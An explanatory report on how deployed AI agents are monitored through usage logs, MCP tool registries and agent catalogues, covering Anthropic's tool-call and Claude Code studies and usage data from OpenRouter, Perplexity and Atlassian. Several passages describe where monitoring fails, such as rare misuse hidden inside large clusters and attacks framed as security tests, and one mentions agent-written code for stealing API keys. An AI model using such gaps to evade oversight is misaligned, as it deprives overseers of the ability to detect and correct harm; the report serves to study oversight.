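# Monitoring deployed AI agents through usage logs, tool registries and agent catalogues

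## What a monitor wants to know and where agents leave records

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, usually several in a row, toward a goal. A tool is a function that other software runs at the model's request, such as a web search, an edit to a file or a bank transfer. An agent with an email tool, for example, can send an email that a chatbot without tools could only draft. Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent, as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents by their use of tools, which is practical because tool use leaves traces that someone can count.

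Governments and AI laboratories want to know what deployed agents do, and they have three main sources. Usage logs are a company's records of the requests, responses or tool calls that pass through its own systems. Tool registries, also called directories, are public lists of tools with their descriptions. Agent catalogues list whole products, with facts about their makers, abilities and safeguards. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), for instance, covers 30 widely used products, favouring depth over breadth. The three sources help answer different questions and differ in coverage, which is the share of all relevant agents, tools or actions that a source contains.

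### How a model asks for a payment

Most agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server, and it may run on the user's computer or on a company's remote machines. The agent product contains an MCP client, which requests the server's list of tools and receives a name, a description and a list of inputs for each. The example below follows the format in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the current specification, with some housekeeping fields left out.

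```json
{
  "name": "pay_invoice",
  "description": "Pay a supplier from the business account",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "payee": { "type": "string" },
      "amount_gbp": { "type": "number" },
      "invoice_number": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["payee", "amount_gbp"]
  }
}
```

This is a tool description, the publisher's own text on what a tool does and what inputs it takes. The model chooses tools largely based on this text, although nothing in the format proves that the code matches it. Under the specification, clients must distrust a tool's annotations (optional notes on how the tool behaves) unless they come from a trusted server. `pay_invoice` is an action tool because it changes something outside the model, whereas a tool that looked up the account balance would only read data.

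To use the tool, the client sends a tool call, which is one request to run the function:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "pay_invoice",
    "arguments": {
      "payee": "Harbour Printing Ltd",
      "amount_gbp": 1840,
      "invoice_number": "HP-2207"
    }
  }
}
```

The description covers every payment the tool could make, and the call covers one of them. The protocol does not require either to include the reason for the payment.

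### Who records the payment

Suppose a bookkeeper uploads an invoice to an agent product and types "pay this invoice". The product sends the instruction, the invoice and the tool descriptions to the company that runs the model. The model outputs a request to run `pay_invoice` with the payee and the amount. The product's client forwards the request to the MCP server, which contacts a payment service to move the money. A confirmation returns by the same route, and each party can keep a record of its part.

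| Stage | What the record can contain | Who holds it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The bill and the order behind it | The firm | The steps the agent took |
| Agent product | The instruction, any approval, the tool calls and their results | The product's maker or the firm | Events at the bank after the confirmation |
| Model provider | The text that entered the model and the calls it requested | The provider | What the product did with the output |
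| MCP server | The tool's name, the inputs and the result | Whoever runs the server | The conversation and calls to other servers |
| Payment service | The account, the payee, the amount and the outcome | The service and the banks | Whether an agent ordered the payment, and why |

The product's log is potentially the fullest, because the product handles every step of a session (all the calls that belong to one run of an agent on one task). *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that deployers, the companies that operate an AI system and serve it to users, generally have access to all of an agent's outputs, whereas a tool provider has access only to those that concern its own service. However, a deployer may choose not to store what users send, out of respect for their privacy. The MCP specification recommends that clients log tool use for audit and that a person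 be able to refuse a call, but it requires neither, so a monitor cannot assume that a given product follows either recommendation.

The model provider sees the text that goes into and comes out of the model. Anthropic cannot tell whether financial trades that Claude orders through its public API are executed, and it cannot reliably group separate API requests into sessions. Some providers also keep fewer records than they could. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that some cloud companies offered business customers language models under no-logging terms, although Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours. A company that makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, can hold records from both.

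The operator of an MCP server sees each call but little of its context. Until July 2026, a server could issue a session ID, which the client repeated on each later call. The protocol version of 28 July removed session IDs, and each request now carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The change makes servers easier to run across many machines, but the operator can no longer use a session ID to link the bookkeeper's payment to, for example, the balance check that came before it.

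Calls can still be linked in other ways. A server can return a reference number for the model to repeat in its next call. Model Context Protocol (2026), in its post on the release candidate, also describes trace identifiers that can follow a call from the agent product through the server to whatever the server contacts next, provided each party along the way passes them on. The caller's identity is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the client supplies its own name, and the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, says clients "should" include that name.

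The payment service's ledger is the best evidence that money moved. The confirmation the product receives comes from the server, and a faulty server could send one without having paid anybody. But the ledger ordinarily doesn't show that an agent was involved. To fill this gap, Chan and colleagues propose agent identifiers, which are labels on an agent's outputs. In a payment, these could be visible to the bank, the other party or the operator of the payment interface.

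Even a full set of logs may not show whether the payment was proper. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public artifacts about agents, including benchmarks and engineering notes, and found tool use clearly present in 40 and monitoring or traces in 37. It warns that a record of a call does not show who authorised it, whether anyone checked the result independently, or what happens if another person disputes the effect. The firm's own rules determine whether the bookkeeper had authority to spend £1,840, and the agent may never process those rules.

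### Five questions

A monitor who knew nothing about `pay_invoice` would have to ask, in this order:

1. Does the tool or agent exist?
2. Has anyone installed it?
3. Do agents call it?
4. Did the action take effect?
5. Did it do harm?

A monitor can answer the first question from a registry for tools and from a catalogue for products, but both give little information. The official Model Context Protocol registry checks that a publisher controls the name it publishes under and leaves the security scanning of code to others, so an entry shows that someone published a description, not that the tool is safe or works. A missing entry shows even less, since a firm can build a payment tool for itself and not list it anywhere. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) makes the same point about whole systems. Outsiders learn about a product on the market from its launch, its users, researchers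 and the press, but they have no such sources for a system that a company uses only internally.

A monitor can use tools' descriptions to sort them by purpose. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, matches public tools to O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. O\*NET also surveys workers on how their decisions usually affect other people or their employer's reputation and money. Stein uses the answers as a rough measure of a tool's stakes, so a payment tool can count as high-stakes even without evidence that anyone has used it to make a payment.

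For the second question, the usual evidence is the download count, the number of times people or machines fetched a package from a software repository. It does not show that anyone ran the package. MCP's main development kits, the code libraries programmers use to build clients and servers, now get close to half a billion downloads a month by the project's own figures, but we can't tell from that how many invoices agents pay. Download counts can also understate use. A customer of a remotely hosted server has nothing to download, so agents could call a tool heavily while its download count stayed at zero.

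Only logs bear directly on the third question, and the answer they give depends on the unit of count, meaning what a statistic counts. The bookkeeper's request is one task for one user in one session, but it might take four tool calls (read the bill, find the supplier, check the balance, pay) and several thousand tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. A provider that counts tokens and a server operator that counts calls will therefore report very different but correct numbers for the same work.

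To answer the fourth question, the monitor usually has to look outside the AI supply chain, to the bank, email host or other service the agent acted on. The fifth requires looking further still. If the printer's bill was forged, the call would be well formed, the payment would settle, and every log along the route would look normal. The firm would discover the loss when the real printer asked to be paid. An investigator would then want the forged bill and the text around it, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cautions that deployers may not be able to monitor such material sufficiently when it comes from users. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue that governments should link information on where companies build models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents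 and wider effects follow, because none of these alone is enough to connect a use of AI to its consequences.

### Why tests before release do not settle the matter

A laboratory can test a model on a thousand sample invoices before release and measure how often it pays the right amount to the right supplier. This is useful, but it measures ability under conditions the tester chose, while all five questions concern what other people build and do after release. The `pay_invoice` tool may not have existed when the laboratory ran its tests. The MCP specification also allows a server's list of tools to change, so even a test of the finished product covers only the tools available that day.

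Chan and colleagues list other changes that testers cannot take into account. Users and deployers retrain models for special purposes, connect them to new tools, and set up repeated calls to a model so that it pursues goals better. Two agents built on the same model can have different tools and instructions. One firm's bookkeeper may approve every payment by hand, while another lets the agent make payments without approval. Anthropic concluded from its own data that an agent's autonomy in practice depends on the model, the user and the product together, and that tests before release therefore cannot fully characterise it.

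The US government has come to a similar view. NIST, its standards agency, calls monitoring after deployment crucial because AI systems vary and behave unpredictably. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops with practitioners in 2025. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), catalogues obstacles to monitoring, which suggests the practice still has far to go.

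### Who can look at the records

A government starts without inside access to nearly all the systems in the table. Stein and colleagues describe three ways for officials to get information. They can rely on research from public sources, which in practice favours registries, download counts and catalogues over logs. They can ask companies for data, but the data will be skewed toward companies that cooperate, which may differ from those that don't. Or they can use legal powers, such as those in the EU AI Act. Legal duties do not necessarily give officials current information either. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that companies can generally meet the Act's duties to update their paperwork through periodic reports, which may not let regulators monitor agents effectively.

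A government may find it easier to get records of a payment than records of an AI agent's request for it. The UK's Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated data from payment companies, and the US regulator of futures markets collects identifying information on traders above a certain size to add up their activity across accounts and brokers. Neither arrangement was a response to AI agents. A financial regulator could probably confirm that £1,840 reached the printer long before it could confirm that a model had requested the transfer.

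Giving monitors more access to records reduces users' privacy. Chan and colleagues point out that when agents act for people across many activities, information about the agents may amount to information about their users. Pseudonymising or aggregating the data doesn't fully protect users, because attackers can sometimes still recover sensitive details. When users run agents with openly available models on their own hardware, no outside company holds a model log.

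A laboratory that monitors its own customers already has the traffic, can decide what to log within the limits of its contracts and the law, and can step in while an agent is still running. It can study millions of tool calls without requesting data from outside. But it sees only the use of its own models, and the public learns only what the laboratory chooses to publish.

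## Anthropic's study of tool calls and coding sessions

In February 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of how much independence people give agents, what they use them for and how risky the agents' actions are. Anthropic used its own logs from late 2025 and early 2026. These were a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products, and logs from Claude Code, its agent for programmers.

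### Many customers or whole sessions

Thousands of customers use the public API, but Anthropic knows little about the products they have built with it. Anthropic therefore analysed each tool call separately, together with the system prompt (the product maker's standing instructions to the model) and the conversation up to that point. If the bookkeeper's payment were in the sample, the record could include the request to pay the printer, but it would not include anything that happened after the call.

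API requests are hard to link into sessions because one customer may run thousands of agents under a single account, and one agent may divide its work among several copies of the model, each with its own conversation. This makes harm harder to detect, since a call that reads a customer list and a call that sends an email can each look ordinary even when the combination is harmful. It also prevents a monitor from converting a percentage of calls into a percentage of sessions. Suppose every session had 50 calls and 0.8% of all calls were irreversible. If no session had more than one of those calls, 40% of sessions would contain an irreversible action. If the irreversible calls were all in sessions that contained no other calls, the figure would be 0.8%. We can't determine from the sample which figure is closer to the truth.

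Anthropic runs Claude Code as well as the model behind it, so it can follow a session from start to finish. It can measure how long the agent works before stopping and determine whether the user or the agent caused the stop. But Claude Code is a single product, and people use it overwhelmingly for software engineering. A finding about how programmers supervise it may not apply to an agent that pays bills.

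Anthropic calls for industry-wide research on how to link API requests while protecting privacy. These aims partly conflict, because linking requests means tracking what one customer's agent does over time.

### How the analysis works

Anthropic's privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the customer records behind their results. They relied on a tool that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, first described for chat conversations and that Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Applied to tool calls, the method works roughly as follows:

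1. Claude answers a fixed set of questions about each call. For `pay_invoice`, it might rate the risk and write "pays a supplier's invoice", leaving out the printer's name.
2. Another model turns each short description into a list of numbers called an embedding. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the descriptions into *k* clusters. It starts with *k* central points, assigns each description to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its cluster, and repeats until the clusters settle.
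4. The tool drops clusters that contain too few calls or too few customers.
5. Claude writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster from a sample of its descriptions. A further check by a model removes summaries that still contain private information.

The researchers then work with the summaries, counts and averages. For the agent study, Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant a failed action would have no consequences, and 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy meant the agent appeared to be following explicit instructions, and high autonomy meant it appeared to be operating independently.

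Anthropic set no strict criteria for the scores in between, so that Claude could consider factors the researchers hadn't anticipated. As a result, a score means little in isolation. A cluster that averages 4 is probably riskier than one that averages 2, but it isn't necessarily twice as risky. Anthropic includes the full prompts in an appendix, so other researchers can inspect the questions.

There is good evidence that the method can sort conversations by topic. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats with known topics, and the method put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. However, this doesn't validate the risk and autonomy scores. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns against citing the published accuracy figures for questions that require Claude to judge a model's behaviour,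 because the original tests did not cover them. For the agent study, the researchers checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could.

According to the same appendix, a cluster's title can sound worse than the typical record in it, because the tool's prompt for writing titles slightly favours clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude tends to name a problem when asked to look for one. If a question gives Claude no way to answer "nothing notable", Claude will find fault in ordinary records too. The agent study included options such as "not inferable" and "other", which should have reduced this problem. Cluster sizes are also unstable, since two runs on the same data produce different clusters.

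The privacy protections are not guaranteed either. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the tool and argued that layers of heuristic protection are insufficient without formal guarantees.

### Uses too rare to appear

Suppose that one API tool call in every 100,000 changes the bank details on a supplier's account. A sample of 998,481 calls would contain about ten of these on average, and usually between 4 and 17. If all ten came from two customers, the cluster might fall below the minimum number of customers, and the tool would drop it. Anthropic says that tasks that only a few customers perform will not appear in the analysis.

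Ten calls in a sample of nearly a million could represent many more in the full traffic. If the API handled a billion tool calls over the period (an invented figure), the same use would account for about 10,000 of them.

The minimum number of calls is a separate obstacle. Annamalai and colleagues, describing the tool, give 50 chats as an example. If the agent study used the same number for tool calls, a use would have to make up about one call in 20,000 to qualify, however many customers it had. A larger sample would help rare uses meet this minimum, but not the minimum number of customers. Ten million calls would include about 100 changes of bank details, which would still come from two customers.

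The ten calls might also never form a cluster of their own, because k-means assigns every description to some cluster. If they joined 990 routine supplier payments with an average risk score of 2, and each of the ten scored 9, the whole cluster would average 2.07. The cluster would remain in the results, but its title and score probably wouldn't reveal the suspicious calls. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to publish separately, which can hide a rare use in the same way.

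In 2026 Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from published clusters. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies. That should make people and their tools harder to identify, but it will also remove more of the unusual uses that a monitor might most want to find.

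The tool is better suited to finding misuse that involves many accounts. Tamkin and colleagues report that it helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated accounts producing search engine spam. Each conversation could look harmless, but together they formed a cluster. To find misuse by one or two customers, a company has to investigate particular accounts, which this kind of study is designed to avoid.

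### What agents did through the API

Claude estimated all the main results for the API from the text around each call. The last column shows each percentage applied to the sample.

| Estimate | Share of tool calls | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---:|---:|
| Software engineering | Nearly 50% | Just under 500,000 |
| From an agent with at least one apparent safeguard | 80% | 799,000 |
| Apparent human involvement of some kind | 73% | 729,000 |
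| Apparently irreversible action | 0.8% | 8,000 |

With almost a million calls, random sampling error for the 0.8% figure is only about 0.02 percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty comes from what Claude could infer and how often it was wrong.

Software engineering accounted for far more tool calls than any other field. Cosmic, a software vendor, lists the values in Anthropic's chart as 49.7% for software engineering, 9.1% for back-office automation and 4.0% for finance and accounting. These are shares of calls, and coding agents make many calls because they edit files repeatedly, so software may not account for half of all agents or tasks. Agents were also used in finance, which accounted for about 40,000 calls in the sample.

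The 80% figure covers safeguards such as restricted permissions and required human approval, which Claude had to infer from the text. A system prompt might say that the agent must get approval before every payment, but the product might not enforce that rule. Claude could also miss safeguards, since a bank might block large transfers without the model receiving any information about the limit.

**Human involvement.** Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. One reason is that a conversation can include text from a person who isn't directing the agent. For example, an agent that moderates website comments reads text from people who aren't supervising it. The estimate that 27% of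 the sampled calls, about 270,000, had no visible human involvement is therefore probably low.

But the upper bound applies only to human involvement that is visible in the text. If the bookkeeper's firm holds every payment in a queue until a manager releases it, the API record may show an agent acting alone. Because of reviews like this, the true rate of human oversight could be higher than 73%. Claude's mistakes and the missing information bias the estimate in opposite directions, and readers cannot tell from the study which effect is larger.

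Human involvement also varied with task complexity. Claude found it in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. It can't directly measure API users' experience, so it can't test the second explanation on the API.

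**Irreversible actions.** Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. Because the category is so small, even a low error rate could distort the count. If Claude wrongly labelled just 0.5% of reversible calls as irreversible, almost 5,000 of the 8,000 cases would be errors. Missed cases would make the count too low. Whether an action can be undone may also depend on facts outside the log, such as whether the bank can recall a transfer.

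The 0.8% figure is reassuring about the typical call, but less so about the total harm agents could do, which depends on how many calls they make and how serious the worst ones are. A bookkeeping agent, for example, might read bills and check balances hundreds of times for each large payment it makes.

### Real and simulated actions look alike

Developers often test agents with imitation tools. A tester can give Claude a tool called `pay_invoice` with the same description and inputs as the real one, then return a message saying the payment succeeded. Claude would make the same call to the real tool, and the API log could contain the same text.

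Anthropic did not separate real actions from tests, and it believes many apparent thefts of data were evaluations. This affects the most alarming results more than the routine ones. Among the published examples, the cluster with the highest average risk score (6.0, with 8.0 for autonomy) involved hidden code for stealing API keys, the credentials that give software access to a service. Security researchers have good reasons to test whether a model will write such code, so the cluster may be mostly tests.

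Other high-risk examples had more ordinary purposes. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk, and deploying fixes to live web applications scored 3.6. A cluster of cryptocurrency trades scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk. Any of these examples could also include simulations.

If most of the apparent attacks were tests, the study overstates how often agents do dangerous things outside tests. But a monitor can't discard everything that resembles a test, because an attacker can describe a real intrusion as a security exercise. Only records from the system the agent acted on, such as a bank's ledger, could show whether an attack was real.

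### Longer runs in Claude Code

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

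The increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic would have expected a jump with each release if better models were the only cause. Anthropic suggests that users were also learning to trust the product and giving it more ambitious work. It concludes from this and from its own staff's use of Claude Code that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3.

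The growth in the length of the longest turns is well documented, but its cause is much less certain. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed relatively stable, so the trend concerns a very small share of turns. Turn length is also an imperfect measure of an agent's independence. Anthropic offers a setting that makes one model generate output 2.5 times faster. If a 45-minute turn were spent entirely on generating output, this setting would cut it to 18 minutes, although the agent would do the same work with the same supervision.

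Changes in who uses the product make the trend even harder to interpret. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, and the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. According to the AI newsletter Latent Space, Anthropic's chart shows a rebound after the release of the model Opus 4.6. If new users could lower the figure, a change in the mix of users could also have helped raise it in the autumn. Tracking people who joined in the same month would help separate the effect of the user mix from other causes. The evidence from Anthropic's staff partly avoids this problem, but staff are unusual users, and Claude itself judged whether their tasks had succeeded.

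Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* offers a partial outside check. It used a private dataset of Claude Code telemetry, the technical records that the product can send to its customers. It found a median session of one minute, with the top 0.1% lasting more than an hour. Jellyfish joined turns into sessions, so its numbers should not match Anthropic's exactly, but both studies show many short runs and a few very long ones.

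In a Hacker News discussion of the Anthropic study, one commenter argued that an agent that works for 45 minutes by making unauthorised calls is more dangerous rather than more autonomous in a useful sense. The commenter proposed measuring how much an agent can accomplish within explicit permissions, which run time alone doesn't measure.

### Approval and interruption

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can instead let the agent proceed without asking, which Anthropic calls auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

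More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users with around ten sessions. Anthropic infers that people move from checking each action in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible because a user who must approve every command has less need to interrupt.

However, the comparison doesn't show that experience alone changed people's behaviour. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to let the agent work alone from the start. They may also have attempted harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions.

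An interruption isn't always an act of oversight. Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone. The figures do not measure how many interruptions prevented harm, or how many harmful actions went ahead because nobody interrupted.

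Claude Code also stops on its own. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason, accounting for 35% of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic regards these pauses as useful oversight, but acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moment.

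### The case against approving every action

Anthropic recommends that companies making models and agent products invest in monitoring after release. For example, it was able to report how users change their supervision over several months only because it had built the means to collect the data. In a separate policy document, Anthropic also supports sharing more of such data across the industry.

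Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action an agent takes, which it says would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would prefer regulators to focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene.

The usage data support part of this argument. Many experienced users choose to stop approving each action, and a long coding task may involve so many small steps that approval becomes a formality. But the study doesn't compare accident rates in sessions with and without approval, so it can't show that the alternative is as safe. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in products that people can use without constant approval requests.

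How easily people can oversee an agent depends on the type of work. Anthropic points out that programmers can run code to see whether it works and review changes before releasing them. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it. A bookkeeper who interrupts an agent after it has paid the wrong supplier is too late to prevent the mistake.

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions might avoid most of the friction. If Anthropic's estimate is roughly right, this rule would affect about eight in every 1,000 tool calls, which weakens the claim that mandatory approval must be burdensome. The rule would still prescribe a form of interaction, and a product would have to recognise irreversible actions reliably.

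### Measurements since February

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) examined about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It estimated that users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Claude took around ten actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than 100.

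The work changed over those seven months. The share of sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Operating software, which includes deploying programs and running automated processes, rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to about 20%. The June report did not repeat the risk scores, but the growth in operating software is relevant to them because deploying a program can affect its users immediately, whereas a programmer can usually review an edit first.

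The researchers could check some of their classifications more reliably, because Claude Code automatically records whether a session added or deleted lines of code. More than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code did show such changes. This supports the estimates of what kind of work people were doing, but it is weaker evidence about who made decisions, for which there is no equally simple record. The study also left out non-interactive use, in which the agent runs without a person taking part in the conversation. Anthropic describes this as a substantial share of activity, and human involvement is probably lowest there.

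Approval rates have also become harder to compare over time, because Anthropic has since introduced a mode in which a model decides whether to block many of the actions that users previously approved by hand. A session without manual approval may now have an automated check that earlier sessions lacked.

In August, Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reported on a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions, and Anthropic's tool applied them to roughly 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of the Claude conversations it studied, counting tasks as consequential if they affect others or are hard to undo. This is compatible with the finding that 0.8% of API calls appeared irreversible, because that figure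 measures whether a single action can be reversed, while the Stanford figure measures the importance of a whole task in a chat, where Claude may only give advice.

The outside groups in the pilot could not read Claude users' conversations, so they tested their questions on a public collection of chats. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude conversations. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody can compare a category with the conversations in it.

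In *We still don't know how people are really using AI* (2026), AI researcher Anka Reuel raises a broader objection to the usage reports that AI companies publish: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." The pilot partly addresses this because the three groups chose their questions and are free to publish unfavourable findings. But Anthropic still ran the analysis and reviewed the results before releasing them. Anthropic also excluded API customers from the pilot, so the outside groups couldn't use it to check the February estimates for tool calls.

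## Usage logs at OpenRouter, Perplexity and Atlassian

Anthropic's logs cover only Claude, but other companies also handle agents' requests, and some deal with many brands of model or agent. OpenRouter forwards developers' requests to models from dozens of companies. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent. Atlassian sells Jira, which teams use to track work, and runs an MCP server that lets other companies' agents read and change customers' records. All three have published figures from their logs.

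### OpenRouter and the choice of model

OpenRouter lets developers pick a model for each request, then sends the request to a company that runs that model. In 2025 it offered more than 300 models from over 60 providers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens of this traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. The researchers, from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, could not read any prompts or answers and used metadata, such as the model, the number of tokens, the account's billing location and whether the request ended in a tool call. If an agent called a tool to make a payment, this metadata would show the tool call but not who the money was for.

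OpenRouter runs a Google text classifier on about 0.25% of prompts to identify their topics. Users who agree to this get a discount, so the sample probably underrepresents firms with confidential work. The classifier reads at most the first 1,000 characters, or roughly 250 tokens of English. Programming requests routinely contain more than 20,000 input tokens, so it may read only about 1% of such a request. That may be enough to recognise a coding task, but the classifier would miss a payment mentioned halfway through.

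Programming grew from roughly 11% of tokens on OpenRouter in early 2025 to over 50% late in the year. The later figure is more reliable because OpenRouter only began tagging consistently in May 2025.

The study also measured the share of tokens in requests that ended with the model calling a tool, which Stein puts at about 15% by late 2025. The figure excludes requests in which the developer offered a tool but the model didn't use it. It also seems to exclude the last step of an agent's run, when the model reports back without calling a tool, so it probably understates how much traffic comes from agents. Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that the median request is now part of an agent-like loop, but their data don't establish this because the study measured individual requests without reconstructing the sessions they belonged to.

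OpenRouter can compare how people use different developers' models, which no single provider can do. Programming and technology made up more than 80% of the tokens sent to Anthropic's Claude, whereas roleplay and casual chat often made up over two thirds of those sent to models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Someone monitoring AI use would therefore conclude that it is mostly for software or mostly for entertainment, depending on which of the two developers' logs they had.

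The mix of uses on OpenRouter depends on prices and promotions, though. Programming often accounted for more than 80% of the tokens for xAI's models until late November 2025, when other uses grew sharply. The change coincided with free access to an xAI model through some consumer applications.

### Comet and the websites it visits

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) studied hundreds of millions of Comet queries from 9 July to 22 October 2025. It counted a query as "agentic" only if the agent took control of the browser or acted on an outside application, such as a calendar, so a web search alone did not qualify. This definition is stricter than OpenRouter's measure, which counts any tool call.

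To find out what people used the agent for, the researchers randomly sampled 100,000 agent users and classified all their agentic queries. On a test set of 1,000 queries, the classifier matched the reference labels for topic 89% of the time and for specific task 81%.

Productivity accounted for 36% of agentic queries and learning for 21%. About 55% of queries were for personal purposes. Computer programming made up 3.7%, less than shopping for goods (8.9%) or managing account settings and profiles (7.4%). Investments and banking made up 2.3%.

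Perplexity can record which websites the agent acts on. Google's document editors accounted for 12% of agentic queries, email services for 11%, LinkedIn for 9% and Amazon for 3.5%. A model provider learns the site only if the browser includes it in the text sent to the model.

A site's operator may not know that a visitor is an agent. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Amazon threatened legal action over the failure of Perplexity's Comet to identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that its assistant works just like a human assistant when it fetches content for a user. If a site cannot distinguish the agent from a human customer, its logs will show an ordinary customer, and a monitor would need Perplexity's logs to identify the agent.

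The study leaves out users and queries that a monitor would want to include: business and government customers, logged-out users, incognito queries, and users who had opted out of data retention for model training. It also excludes queries that triggered more than one browser-control, MCP or API call, to keep each user's intent clear. Yang and colleagues describe these queries as rare, but they may include some of the agent's most complicated work.

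Errors also arise before the classification by topic. The model Comet uses to decide whether a query calls for browser control has a precision and recall of 0.90. So about one in ten of the queries it flags doesn't call for browser control, and it misses about one in ten of those that do.

Early users also have a large influence on the results. People who had access from 9 July, when Comet was open only to top-tier subscribers and selected people on a waiting list, were 4.3% of users but made 18.9% of agentic queries.

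### Calls that arrive at Atlassian

Atlassian reports that more than one million people use its MCP server each month and that agents make over five million tool calls through it every working day. Nearly a third of these calls, roughly 1.6 million a day, are to action tools that write data, such as creating a task in Jira or updating its status. About 44% of the server's users are not on software teams.

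The figures come from an Atlassian blog post that doesn't explain its method or give the exact period covered. The post says the server became generally available less than six months earlier. *Rovo MCP Server Formalizes AI Access to Enterprise Work Data* (Ashley, 2026) covered that release on 12 February, so the figures probably describe the first half of 2026 or the summer. Atlassian was also promoting the product, and nobody outside the company can check the figures.

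Five million calls a day among a million users is about 105 calls per user per month, assuming 21 working days. Usage may vary widely around this average, from people who occasionally look up a task to automated systems that run all day.

Like the bank in the payment example, Atlassian holds the record the agent is trying to change. If an agent asks to mark a task as finished, Atlassian can check whether the task's status changed.

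It also receives calls from competing products. Atlassian lists ChatGPT, Claude, Cursor, Devin and Mistral among the clients that can connect. The blog post doesn't break the figures down by brand, though Atlassian could in principle compare how often each brand's agents write to Jira or make calls that fail. The brand also doesn't always identify the model, since a product like Cursor can run on models from several companies. Like other operators of MCP servers, Atlassian doesn't receive the conversation behind each call.

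Atlassian's customers may see much less of their agents' activity than Atlassian does. *Atlassian Rovo (Remote) MCP Server*, guidance from Defra, the UK's environment department, recommends a premium Atlassian service whose logs identify which AI tool ran and when. Without it, an agent's actions appear as standard API requests, which are difficult to distinguish from a person's, so a firm could struggle to count the edits its agents make. A feature request on Atlassian's public issue tracker, *MCP Server*, proposes a dashboard showing calls by tool, user and connected AI client.

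### How the unit of count changes the result

OpenRouter counts tokens, Perplexity counts queries and Atlassian counts tool calls. The choice of unit can affect which use looks dominant. For example, if an agent product handles 10 coding tasks that take 200 tool calls each and 90 booking tasks that take five each, coding accounts for 10% of the tasks but about 82% of the tool calls.

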